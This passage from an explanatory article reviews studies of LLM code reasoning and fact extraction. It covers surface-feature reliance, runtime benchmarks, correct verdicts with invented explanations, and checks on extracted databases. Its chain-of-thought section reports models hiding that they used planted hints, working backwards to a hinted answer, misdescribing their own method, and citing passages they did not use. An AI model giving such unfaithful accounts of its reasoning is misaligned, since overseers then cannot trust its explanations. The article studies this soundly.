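| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

Lu and colleagues report average drops of 26.7% and 14.5%, which the scores show are percentage points. In relative terms, the models lost half their score with the basic prompt and nearly a quarter with the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 improved with the hint, and its answers mentioned the inserted changes, so it had recognised that they were inserted.

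The researchers conclude that the models rely on surface features. The results from renaming support this more clearly than those from adding dead code, because dead code also makes a program longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. The published averages do not separate the two.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given the complete formal rules of a small C-like language could tell if a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. In one version of the language, familiar operators swapped meanings. `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division, so `3045 * 0` was a division by zero. In another version, new symbols replaced the familiar operators and keywords.

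On programs written by people, the median drop in accuracy was 19 points when symbols traded meanings and 32 points when new symbols replaced them. But the two strongest models tested lost more accuracy with traded meanings than with new symbols. With one of the two notations for the rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% on the normal language, 98% with new symbols and 77% with traded meanings. It could learn the meaning of an unknown symbol but had trouble overriding the meaning it had already learned for a familiar one.

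The test used only open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial ones. The scoring was also strict, giving no credit to a model that recognised an illegal operation but cited the neighbouring rule.

Few real programs redefine `+`, but many contain a function whose name no longer fits what it does. The results suggest that a model may record what the name implies instead of what the function does.

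### Comparing answers with real runs

Researchers can avoid disputes over the right answer by running the program and recording what happens. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for call graphs, which list the functions that each function calls. Its test set has 2,129 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. GPT-5.4 added a short driver to each program so that the program could run on its own, and tracing software recorded every call. The models then had to list the calls from the source code alone.

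Claude Opus 4.6 did best of ten models, with a recall of 81.9%, a precision of 65.8% and an F1 score of 72.9%. About a third of the calls it listed never took place. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 60.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 31.8% because it left out most of the calls.

Li and colleagues examined a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's false calls and found three main causes, though they do not say how common each was.

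- **Branches that did not run.** A JavaScript function called `parse_simple` joins its two inputs if the first is text and the second is a list. Otherwise it calls `inherit`. The driver supplied text and a list, so `inherit` never ran, but the model listed it.
- **Declared types.** A Java program closes an object that the source declares as a `Directory`, a general type. During the run the object was a `ZipRODirectory`, a more specific type with its own way of closing. The model named the general version.
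- **Naming conventions.** When a program created an object, the model listed the name of the class as if it were a function. The tracing software did not record it that way.

The last cause has little to do with understanding code. It may matter more for small models. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,454 other programs raised its F1 score from 9.5% to 65.1%, and Li and colleagues attribute much of that gain to the model learning the benchmark's format for calls.

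`inherit` is correct in a record of the functions that `parse_simple` can call, but an error in a record of the functions it called on this input. A field named only "calls" doesn't specify which of the two the model should extract.

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 480 questions about 12 large Python projects. The models could browse the files but not run them. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 37.7% of the questions correctly. The first row of the table covers questions about several test runs, and the other rows cover questions about a single run.

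| What the question asks | GPT-5.4 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| What stays true in every run | 81% | 70% |
| Which lines run inside one function | 70% | 54% |
| Which errors the program raises and handles | 64% | 42% |
| What values the variables hold | 48% | 25% |
| How execution moves between functions | 26% | 16% |
| Where each value came from (data flow) | 7% | 2% |

Data flow links each use of a variable to the assignment that supplied its value. Suppose a program sets `x` to 1, sets it to 2 inside an `if` branch and then prints `x`. The printed value comes from the second assignment if the branch ran, and from the first if it didn't. GPT-5.4 got none of the questions about data flow across several test runs right.

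An answer counts as correct only if it matches the recorded one exactly, which is difficult for long lists. One question about the mathematics library SymPy had 44 pairs of assignments and uses. A model with a 95% chance of getting each pair right would get all 44 right only 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10% of the time, if its errors were independent. A model can therefore score near zero even when it gets many pairs right. GPT-5.4's answer to the SymPy question was far off, though. It listed 260 pairs because it continued into helper functions that the question did not cover. The researchers read all 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers in the benchmark and judged that 93% differed substantially from what had happened.

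GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, and newer models may do better on both benchmarks.

A likely reason for these errors is that models learn mostly from source code, which seldom shows what happens when it runs. Bayer and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on 3,208 traces, step-by-step logs in which an analysis program had found a bug. With extended reasoning on, the share of violations the model found rose from 48.0% to 67.3%. Its accuracy on sound programs fell from 85.4% to 78.0%, although overall accuracy rose. The researchers attributed the low score to answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, which counted as wrong. When the trained model reached a verdict, it cleared 90.8% of the sound programs, close to the untrained model's 91.2% without extended reasoning. Training on the same C files without the traces instead made the model worse at finding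 violations, at least with extended reasoning off.

### Guessing the missing code

A model seldom receives a whole project, so it has to assume something about the parts it cannot see. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, show how much can depend on one missing line. They ask whether a short C function always returns zero. The function receives a structure `s` with a field `a`, which holds or leads to some numbers, and does three things:

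1. It saves the location of those numbers in `p`.
2. It fills the whole of `s` with zeros.
3. It returns the first number at the saved location.

The definition of the structure is missing, and there are two plausible ones.

- If `a` is a list of numbers inside the structure, then `p` is an alias for part of `s`. Filling `s` with zeros also clears the numbers, and the function returns zero.
- If `a` is a pointer to numbers stored elsewhere, the function clears only the pointer inside `s`. The numbers survive, `p` still leads to them, and the result can be anything.

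Liu and colleagues define a completion as any program that contains the given code and fills in the rest. Whether a claim about the code is true depends on which completions are considered reasonable, and that is a separate decision. A claim that the code has a bug is correct if at least one reasonable completion has the bug, while a claim that the code is safe is correct only if every reasonable completion is safe.

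On this account, a model can go wrong in two ways, both of which people tend to call hallucination. It can assume the wrong context and reason correctly from there, or assume the right context and reason badly.

The data-transfer program curl provides an example of the first. An AI-generated bug report claimed that its function `storebuffer`, which stores one character and moves to the next position, could write past the end of a buffer. The function has no check against this, and a caller that provides one byte of space and calls it twice will cause the error. This reasoning is sound for the function alone but wrong for curl, whose developers rejected the report because callers are supposed to check the remaining space first.

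Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 27 false claims, 12 from rejected curl reports and 15 about short programs from coding contests. For each claim, they asked GPT-5.4 to write a reasonable completion that produced the claimed error when run. Given only the function in question, it succeeded for 11 claims, each time by relying on an assumption that did not hold in the real program. It succeeded for none after the researchers added the missing facts to the prompt by hand. They chose those facts already knowing why the claims were false. The result shows that the 11 errors depended on missing context, but an extraction system would have to find that context itself.

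Giving a model more code does not always help. Sistla and colleagues gave their agent the definitions of `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()`, and it still reasoned incorrectly about whether the two programs were equivalent. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which redundant context made a model's analysis less accurate.

An extraction system can at least record the assumption. The claim "`storebuffer` can write past the end of its buffer" is false for curl as it stands, but it becomes true if the system adds "if the caller has not checked the remaining space". A reviewer who reads that condition also knows to look up the places in curl that call the function.

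## How can an answer be right and its reasoning invented?

A model can find a real bug and explain it by describing something the program never does. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* gives the example of a C function that removes an entry from a cache, a store of data kept for quick access.

```
entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
if (!e) return;
cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
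if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
}
audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
```

The field `refs` counts the parts of the program that still use the entry. When the count falls to zero, the function calls `free` to release the memory holding the entry's name, and then the memory holding the entry itself. The last line still reads the name to log it, although that memory may already hold something else. Programmers call this mistake a use after free.

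A model correctly reported a use after free in this function. According to its explanation, `cache_remove` frees the entry, so the next line reads freed memory when it accesses `e->refs`. But `cache_remove` does not free the entry. It only deletes the key from an index. The model relied on an outdated comment beside the call, even though it also had the code of `cache_remove`. A developer who trusted the explanation might move the test of `e->refs` above the call, and the log line would still read freed memory.

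### How common is this?

Lu and colleagues, who sorted faulty explanations into 12 types, also counted how often a right verdict came with a faulty explanation. They had ten models judge 114 real flaws and the repaired version of each, once with a hint about the type of flaw and once without. GPT-5 then compared the cause each model named with a reference cause. In 725 of the 2,394 right verdicts (30.3%), the causes did not match. The share was 34.6% without the hint (406 of 1,172) and 26.1% with it (319 of 1,222).

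In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text. The real flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which read past the end of its input. The model described that call as good practice.

Experts checked 400 of GPT-5's comparisons and disagreed with 9% of its mismatches and 1.5% of its matches. If the same error rates hold among the right verdicts, the corrected number of wrong causes is

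725 × 0.91 + 1,669 × 0.015 ≈ 685,

or 28.6%, so the judge's mistakes change little.

Not every mismatch is an invented cause, because GPT-5 also counted explanations that were too general as mismatches. It also accepted explanations with an invented step if the final cause was right. The 30.3% includes repaired code, where the right verdict is "safe" and there is no cause to name. The gap can be much wider on vulnerable code alone, where Llama 3.1 8B, without the hint, flagged more than 80% of the functions but named the right cause for fewer than 10%.

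*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* tested newer models. Two security experts read the free-text answers of four models on 64 pairs of functions, or 128 answers per model. Each pair was a function with a use-after-free bug and its repaired version.

| Model | Right verdict (128 functions) | Right type of flaw (64 vulnerable functions) | Both versions called vulnerable (64 pairs) | Cites outside knowledge (128 answers) | Makes claims the given code cannot confirm (128 answers) |
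|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 58% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | 44% | 34% |

The abstract reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but this does not follow from these figures because none of the columns is limited to correct verdicts. Of the outside knowledge Claude Sonnet 5 cited, 61% was wrong, but that amounts to only about 27% of its answers (0.44 × 0.61). Adding the 34% of answers with unconfirmed claims brings the total to 61%, if no answer had both faults. The same sum is at most 28% for each of the other three models.

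GPT-5.5 raised a false alarm on 49% of the repaired functions and correctly cleared the other 51%. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions, since the average of 69% and 51% is 60%. The column on types of flaw shows that it named a use after free in only 16% of the vulnerable functions. It therefore gave the wrong type of flaw for more than three quarters of the vulnerable functions it flagged.

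The researchers then had six models write their reasoning as structured records, and an automated auditor checked more than 9,000 of these against the code. The table gives the share of records with each fault.

| Fault | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing or made up | 51% | 48% |
| A step on a path that the record never defines | 23% | 22% |
| A relevant operation left out of the sequence | 31% | 31% |
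| Memory freed or used in a way the code does not support | 39% | 39% |
| Reasoning and conclusion disagree | 64% | 59% |

On this evidence, a reader can't tell from a correct verdict whether the explanation is sound. But several of the faults are omissions or bookkeeping errors, so these figures too are higher than the rate of invented reasoning.

### Where do the invented steps come from?

Invented reasoning does not seem to come mainly from uncertainty about the answer. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) gave models the correct answer and asked only for a justification, and the reasoning did not consistently improve.

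Another possibility is that a model recognises a familiar pattern, settles on a verdict and then writes reasons for it. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, six models judged the same 1,468 functions. All six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, while only 37 real flaws were missed by all six. The auditor found a fault in the reasoning for 98% of those false alarms. In about a third of 777 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the explanations for both versions contained exactly the same faults.

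The repeated faults are weaker evidence than they look. A repair may change only a line or two, so a model that misread the rest of the function would repeat its mistakes however it reached its verdict. The shared false alarms are harder to explain another way, because models from different developers reliably flag some of the same safe code as dangerous.

Models also invent steps when part of the code is missing. A program leaks a resource, such as an open file, if it never releases it. To confirm a leak, a reader has to follow every path out of the function, including any that continue outside the excerpt. On this type of flaw, the six models flagged 75% of the real leaks and 73% of the safe functions, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. In 58.2% of cases, their explanations included operations that were unsupported or out of order, compared with 38.6% for NULL pointer flaws,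 which a reader can more often check within one function. One explanation listed a release operation, `nullify(image)`, that appears nowhere in the code.

Leaks and NULL pointers also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the length of the excerpt. The experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier gives more direct evidence, because GPT-5.4 could no longer produce the false errors once the prompt contained the missing facts.

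A model can also use outside knowledge in place of evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 called a Linux function safe because, it said, the kernel always calls it with a valid argument. That may be true, but nothing in the prompt showed it. For another function, the model called both the vulnerable and the repaired version vulnerable and cited a public vulnerability number. The citation doesn't support these answers, because a vulnerability number cannot show whether the code at hand still has the flaw. The researchers object instead that the number belongs to a reference-counting mistake, not a use after free, but this is not decisive because a wrong count can cause a use after free.

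### Does written reasoning show what determined the answer?

An explanation can misstate the source, as in the cache example, or misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A reader can check an explanation against the source, but testing whether it is faithful takes experiments on the model.

Many of these experiments concern the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written steps to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the model can also go from the prompt to the answer directly, bypassing the written steps.

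*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that create such a shortcut on purpose. In one, the prompt contained a hint such as "the answer is C", and the models usually adopted the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it led to 4.

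A model's account of its own method can also be wrong when nobody has planted a hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with a learned shortcut for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it had found the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares models' answers to pairs of opposite questions. Some models gave the same answer to both questions and changed their argument to fit, for example by applying different geographical standards to the same two places. Across eight models, in a median of 18% of the pairs with unfaithful reasoning, the model used the same facts both times but reasoned from them differently.

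Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. The models in these experiments are also old. In later work, whether the written steps matter depends on how hard the task is.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that the small model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning and had the model continue from there. If the steps determine the answer, the error should carry through to the final answer. It did in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the school problems, the model still reached the right answer in most cases despite the error.

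The errors in the school problems were mostly changed numbers and the others were false statements, so the three rates are not strictly comparable. But the pattern also held when Jia and Mu inserted the same kind of error. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in hard arithmetic (64.5%) as in the school problems. The test shows whether an answer depends on the text before it, but not whether that text describes the model's internal computation.

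*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence inside the models. It trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while the model was still reasoning. On questions that mainly needed recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the text could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed the answer at nearly the same pace as the probes. Models also changed course in writing almost only in answers where their internal confidence had shifted, so these passages did reflect something happening inside the model.

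*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe of a model's internal activity could sometimes predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call an outside tool. The researchers then altered that activity to push the decision the other way. This reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision instead of arguing against it.

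Current models can easily copy a stated temperature from an article. None of these experiments tested extraction directly, but if their results carry over, the reason a model gives for such a value will often have had no effect on it, while the reasoning a model gives when diagnosing a difficult bug is more likely to have shaped the diagnosis.

The paper closest to this problem, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), is about citations. Its example is a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model can answer from its training, then find a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, but the document had no part in the answer. Similarly, a model could use its training to answer that MgB2 becomes superconducting at 39 K, then quote the sentence in the article that says so.

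Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when the passages they receive contain the same answer. When a value such as a year appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, they replaced it in the passages with a false value and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. The four largest of the six models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as to answers drawn from the passages. A standard program for checking whether a passage supports a claim could not tell the two groups apart.

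Qwen2.5 7B relied on memory more often when the false year was further from the true one, in 4.6% of cases when it was 2 to 5 years off and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible source. All six models are old and small, with at most 15 billion parameters.

Faithful reasoning can still be incorrect, because a model can accurately report a bad argument that it used. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of faithfulness and whether the answers were right.

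Training can improve a model's explanations without making its answers more accurate. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) compares two versions of GPT-5.2 on spotting false definitions of software terms. Graded only on their answers, the two were almost equal, at 96.1% for the version trained to reason and 96.2% for the other. But the version trained to reason almost always gave correct explanations, while the other's contained some mistakes.

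### An audit that graded reasons and results separately

*RealCompanion* provides a rare direct comparison outside code. It is a collection of conversations between ten people and an AI companion, with records of what the companion needed to know to answer a given message. For each record, a model decided where to find what the person was referring to, such as in the current exchange or a much older one. The model wrote its reason in the same step so that nobody would have to reconstruct it afterwards.

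A different model then compared the reasons with the ten messages before each message in question. The reason failed to justify the decision in 395 of 1,533 records (25.8%). The most common error was a claim that something was absent from the recent messages when it was there. A check of the model-written reference replies in the same records found problems with only 7 (0.46%).

The researchers themselves read 40 of the reasons that the auditing model had flagged and 50 that it had not. They confirmed that 34 of the flagged reasons were wrong and found nothing wrong with the unflagged ones. If that rate holds for all the flagged reasons, about 336 reasons, or 22%, were wrong.

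The contrast with 0.46% is real but overstated, because the project had already repaired or withdrawn many faulty replies, while it left the reasons as the model wrote them. The reasons were also meant to justify the decision about location, not the reply. Of the 395 flagged records, 80 (5.2% of all records) also had a doubtful decision. Bad reasons were thus about five times as common as doubtful decisions, a smaller ratio than the headline figures suggest.

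A later step had checked the cited messages against the conversation. The researchers relied on that check instead of the model's explanation, so they did not change any decision just because its explanation was bad.

### Does it matter if the value is right?

An engineer might object that a correct database doesn't need correct explanations. The objection fails when the explanation is part of the database. A record of the cache bug might look like this:

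| Field | Value | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Yes | Yes |
| Type | Use after free | Yes |
| Cause | `cache_remove` frees the entry before the function reads `refs` | No |
| Fix | Read `refs` before calling `cache_remove` | No |

Someone who checked only the first two fields would accept a record that is half wrong. The error could also spread, because some systems turn the record of one bug into a rule for finding others. A rule based on this cause would flag every harmless use of an entry after `cache_remove` and miss the log line. Lu and colleagues found that even the strongest models rarely both named the right cause in vulnerable code and recognised that the repaired version was safe. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each did so for fewer than 30% of pairs.

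The objection is much stronger when the extracted fact is a temperature. If the record and the article both give 39 K for MgB2, an invented remark about a resistance test does no harm once a program has deleted it. Checking the remark would take time and leave the database unchanged.

Even when only the answer is kept, errors in the written reasoning can warn that the answer is wrong, but only on some tasks. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to calculate medical scores from patient notes and to write its reasoning as a list of named steps. For scores based on a set of rules, the model skipped or repeated a rule in 14% of cases. Its final answer was right in 21% of those cases and in 47% of the others. For scores based on a formula, the written arithmetic was wrong in 49% of cases, but the final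 answers were about as accurate with wrong arithmetic (84%) as with right arithmetic (83%). One likely reason is that answers within a set tolerance counted as correct, so an answer could contain a small arithmetic error and still be accepted.

The explanation also matters if developers use the results to train another model. In an example from Leng and colleagues, a model applies the wrong measurement to one rule, skips the next and does not check the units for the last. The final score is still right, so training that rewards only the score would reinforce all three mistakes. The next patient's score may depend on the skipped rule.

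## Which errors can mechanical checks catch?

A mechanical check is a fixed rule or program that accepts or rejects a field without a language model's judgement. It takes little enough computation to run on every record in a database, and it always gives the same result for the same input. However, it can test only what someone has written as a rule, such as whether a number appears in the source.

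The superconductor database that Lu released in November 2026 relies on five mechanical checks. The model MiniMax-M3.1-Flash read 26,184 papers and proposed 19,576 records. A filter removed 8,076 records because they named a substance that is not a superconductor, a mistake Lu considers typical of models reading reference lists. After the checks and the merging of duplicates, 3,137 records remained, each stored with the sentence its value came from.

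| Check | Requirement | Values rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The number appears in the paper | 644,438 |
| Material | The text with the number names the material | 13,121 |
| Range | The temperature is possible for that family of materials | No count given |
| Origin | The sentence does not describe a calculation | 1,693 |
| Agreement | The value fits those in other papers on the same material | No count given |

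### Five checks on a transition temperature

The model must supply a quotation for each numerical value, and a program searches the paper for the quotation. The program first removes differences in typography, since a paper may print "39 K" in italics or split it across two lines, but it still treats "39 K" and "39.5 K" as different. A simple match is not enough for quotations under 24 characters, because a phrase as short as "Tc 200 K" could appear in many papers.

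A number can pass this check even if the source sentence means the opposite of the extracted record. One record that passed all five checks gives the compound FeSe a transition temperature of 6.5 K, but according to the source sentence, the films were *not* superconducting down to 6.5 K.

**Material.** The text that contains the value must also name the material, directly or by another name. Lu introduced this check because of errors such as storing the 39 K of MgB2 under YBa2Cu3O7, which the pipeline did after reading a paragraph that gave the temperatures of both. The check works when each material has its own sentence. But as Lu describes it, the check would miss the same error in the sentence "MgB2 becomes superconducting at 39 K and YBa2Cu3O7 at 92 K", because it names both materials.

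The material check can also miss a value assigned to the wrong form of a material. Bulk FeSe becomes superconducting near 8 K, but a paper reported 109 K for a single layer of FeSe on another material. Lu cites confusing the two as a mistake that the check prevents, yet the finished database still lists bulk FeSe at 109 K, the highest value for any iron-based superconductor. The check doesn't reject the value because the sentence names FeSe.

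The program's range check rejects any transition temperature above 200 K, except for hydrides (compounds rich in hydrogen), which can reach higher temperatures. Single elements have tighter limits. Lu considers it worse to accept a wrong value than to reject a real measurement, but the limits are wide enough to accept FeSe at 109 K and a cuprate (a copper oxide superconductor) at 175 K. The 175 K figure came from rescaling a theoretical result.

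Range checks work better when the wrong number is far from any possible value. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) gives an example from a database of electro-optic materials, which bend light differently when a voltage is applied. One record gave cadmium telluride a coefficient of 110 picometres per volt, far above any reported value. The source paper gives 15.5, and its "110" described the direction in which the crystal was cut. Because "110" does appear in the source paper, searching the text for the number would not have exposed the error.

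Papers often give a predicted and a measured temperature in the same paragraph, so the program checks the words near each value and rejects the value if they describe a calculation. If no nearby words indicate whether the value was measured or calculated, as in a table of predicted structures, the database keeps the extraction model's classification. If a sentence contains wording for both, the program treats the value as measured. In a sample of 500 records, a judge model later found 38 calculated values, 15 of which the database had marked as measured.

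The last check looks for agreement between papers. It groups values for the same compound that lie within 1 K of one another, and if no group dominates, it keeps the best-documented record. It also drops a calculated value if another paper has measured the same compound. The final round of merging and dropping cut the database from 3,185 records to 3,137 and the number marked as calculated from 233 to 185, so the net loss of 48 records was entirely in calculated values.

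### What do the rejections show?

Of the 659,252 rejections, 644,438 (almost 98%) were for numbers or words that the program could not find in the paper. Lu attributes most of these to the fact that most papers do not report most properties, so 644,438 is not a count of values the model invented. The transition temperature, which nearly every paper on superconductors gives, had 53,579 such rejections. Seven less commonly reported properties, such as the strongest magnetic field the material can withstand, had between 75,955 and 79,341 each.

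The rejection totals are also too large to come from the proposed records alone. Each record has up to ten properties, so 19,576 records contain at most 195,760 values, less than a third of the number rejected. The count must therefore include data from an earlier stage, and it may include fields the model left blank. The seven less common properties each had about three rejections per paper, although papers do not report them equally often. That would make sense if the program counted a failure for almost every material in every paper, whether or not the model had entered a value.

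The two smaller counts are easier to interpret. The 13,121 rejections for naming the wrong material and the 1,693 for calculations all concern transition temperatures that the program had already found in the paper, so a search for the number alone would miss these kinds of error.

A database can avoid the confusion by counting blanks separately, as Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, did for 5.5 million records about tropical plants, aquatic species and pets. The model considered 10.8 million possible values, with these results:

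| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 53.0% |
| Left blank by the model | 37.5% |
| Rejected because the quotation was not in the source | 9.5% |
| Rejected because the value or field was not on the permitted list | 0.1% |

If Wang had counted blanks as rejections, the rejection rate would have been 47% instead of just under 10%. A check is also worth repeating on the finished database. The paper's filter was supposed to accept only exact quotations, but among stored records that included a quotation, a later search found it in the source for only 90.1%.

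### Right values that fail, and wrong values that pass

Lu did not measure how many of the rejected values were correct. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on a much smaller task in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*. They had two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, fill 76 fields from the Chinese records of a satellite vibration test. Each model read five versions of the text and had to quote a passage for every value. A program then checked whether the quotation was in the text and matched the value, and applied extra rules to certain fields.

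The program removed 61 values, of which 53 had been correct. Many of the correct values had shortened or incomplete quotations. This is a poor ratio, but the models made so few mistakes that there was little else to remove. In every version, at least 99.5% of the remaining facts were correct, but the share of facts recovered fell to 89% in the worst case. Wu and colleagues wrote some of the rules after seeing the models' errors, so the same rules would probably do worse on new documents.

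One error shows why the general check needed extra rules. The records set a limit of 65 g on how strongly the structure could vibrate (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). In some outputs, Qwen-plus entered 65 g as the level at which to abort the test, which the records do not state. Its quotation was genuine and contained the number, so the general check accepted it. Only a rule that required the quotation to mention aborting removed the value.

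*FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking answers about company finances, has the same gap. It discards any quotation that is not in the documents or does not contain the number it is meant to support. However, the model still assigns each number to a period, unit and company, and no check guarantees that these assignments are correct.

Quotation checks also miss omissions. Wu and colleagues deliberately removed one axis from a list of the three along which the satellite part had been tested. The quotation was still genuine and the two remaining axes were correct, so the check passed the list. Finding the missing axis required comparing the list with the other model's output or with the measurement files.

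Rules from physics can reject values that would pass any quotation check. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (Datta, 2026) describes a program that rejects coefficients forbidden by the symmetry of certain crystals, and values that lack the context needed to interpret them. Of 816 candidate values for electro-optic materials, it accepted 414, held 215 for review and rejected 187. Datta compared the results with 303 values certified by hand. Only 51% of the extracted records matched in every field, and they covered 48% of the certified values. The program has no rule to catch a physically possible value assigned to the wrong material or temperature.

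### Turning an explanation of code into logic

A program can search an article for "39 K", but it cannot search code for "this variable never received a value". Someone first has to put the claim into a form with a fixed meaning. Sistla and colleagues did this with Datalog, a language made up of facts and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Their system works in four steps:

1. An agent explores the code and explains the bug in prose.
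2. A model finds any code that the explanation skipped and lists the lines through which the bad value passes.
3. The model translates this list into facts, using a fixed vocabulary.
4. A Datalog program tests whether the facts prove that there is a bug.

Consider this invented example, in which the program never gives `x` a value:

```
1  int x;
2  int y = x;
3  print(y);
```

The model might produce three facts: `x` has no value at line 1, its content flows to `y` at line 3, and the program uses `y` at line 3. Under the rule, there is a bug if a variable without a value flows to a place where the program uses it. The three facts together satisfy the rule. If the model omitted the flow fact, the answer would be "don't know".

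A full proof would need to show that the code supports the facts and that the facts support the conclusion. Sistla and colleagues check only the second, so their check can find a gap in an argument but not a false premise. If line 1 were `int x = 0;` and the model still stated that `x` had no value, the proof would succeed.

They tested the method on 20 real bugs of this kind, which a testing tool had already confirmed by running the program. The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The system confirmed 18 of these, or 36 when it repeated the translation up to five times and combined the facts. The published result, 13 of 20, counts the bugs for which the system confirmed at least one explanation, while the rate per valid explanation was 41% (36 of 88).

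Most of the failures happened because the model left out facts from its own explanation. Combining facts from several translations is safe only if the facts are true, because adding facts can only make a conclusion easier to prove. Sistla and colleagues consider it safe because each translation only fills gaps. They report that the system confirmed no invalid explanation, although there were only 12 it could have wrongly confirmed.

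They also used the method to check whether two versions of a program do the same thing. The rules for this check treat two function calls as equal only if the functions have the same name and equal inputs, so the check rejected the model's claim that the versions with `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were equivalent.

The agent misjudged 8 of 20 pairs of programs. The system caught the 6 errors where the agent had called different programs equivalent, but missed the 2 where the agent had called equivalent programs different. A rule that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught and missed the same errors. The system did better than this rule on only 3 pairs, where it confirmed that the programs were equivalent.

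It also rejected 3 of the agent's 12 correct answers. In one, a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent series of `if` statements, and the vocabulary could not express the equivalence. The researchers picked 15 of the 20 pairs because the vocabulary was sufficient for them, so results on ordinary code could be worse.

### Checking the explanation against the code

VERA, the auditor described in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, does compare a model's claims with the code. It produced the counts of faulty reasoning in the previous section. Instead of explaining a flaw in prose, the model must fill in a record with four parts:

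- **Scope:** the relevant variables, and the operations that reserve, use or release memory
- **Trace:** the order of those operations on each path through the code, and how each one changes the state of the memory
- **Properties:** whether the code has each type of flaw
- **Conclusion:** whether the code is vulnerable

VERA then checks the record in eight stages. Some use a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, while others compare parts of the record with one another. Two rely on a judge model, and the verdict stage partly relies on one.

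To test the stages, the researchers planted about 2,800 errors, such as a missing operation or a reversed verdict, in records written by Claude Sonnet 5. The last column gives the share of errors each stage found, as a range across five types of error. For stages that used a judge model, the range also covers three judge models.

| Stage | Requirement | Method | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
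| Scope | The record lists the right variables and operations | Parser | 53–68% |
| Assumptions | The code or the record supports every claim | Judge model | 20–100% |
| Paths | Every step is on a path that the record defines | Comparison within the record | 100% |
| Dead code | No evidence comes from lines that can never run | Parser | 44–91% |
| Coverage | The trace omits no listed operation on a variable it follows | Comparison within the record | 59–71% |
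| Transitions | Each change of state fits the operation and its place in the code | Fixed rules applied to the code | 100% |
| Aliases | A change to memory applies to every name for it | Judge model | 17–100% |
| Verdict | The conclusion fits the earlier parts | Fixed rules and a judge model | 100% |

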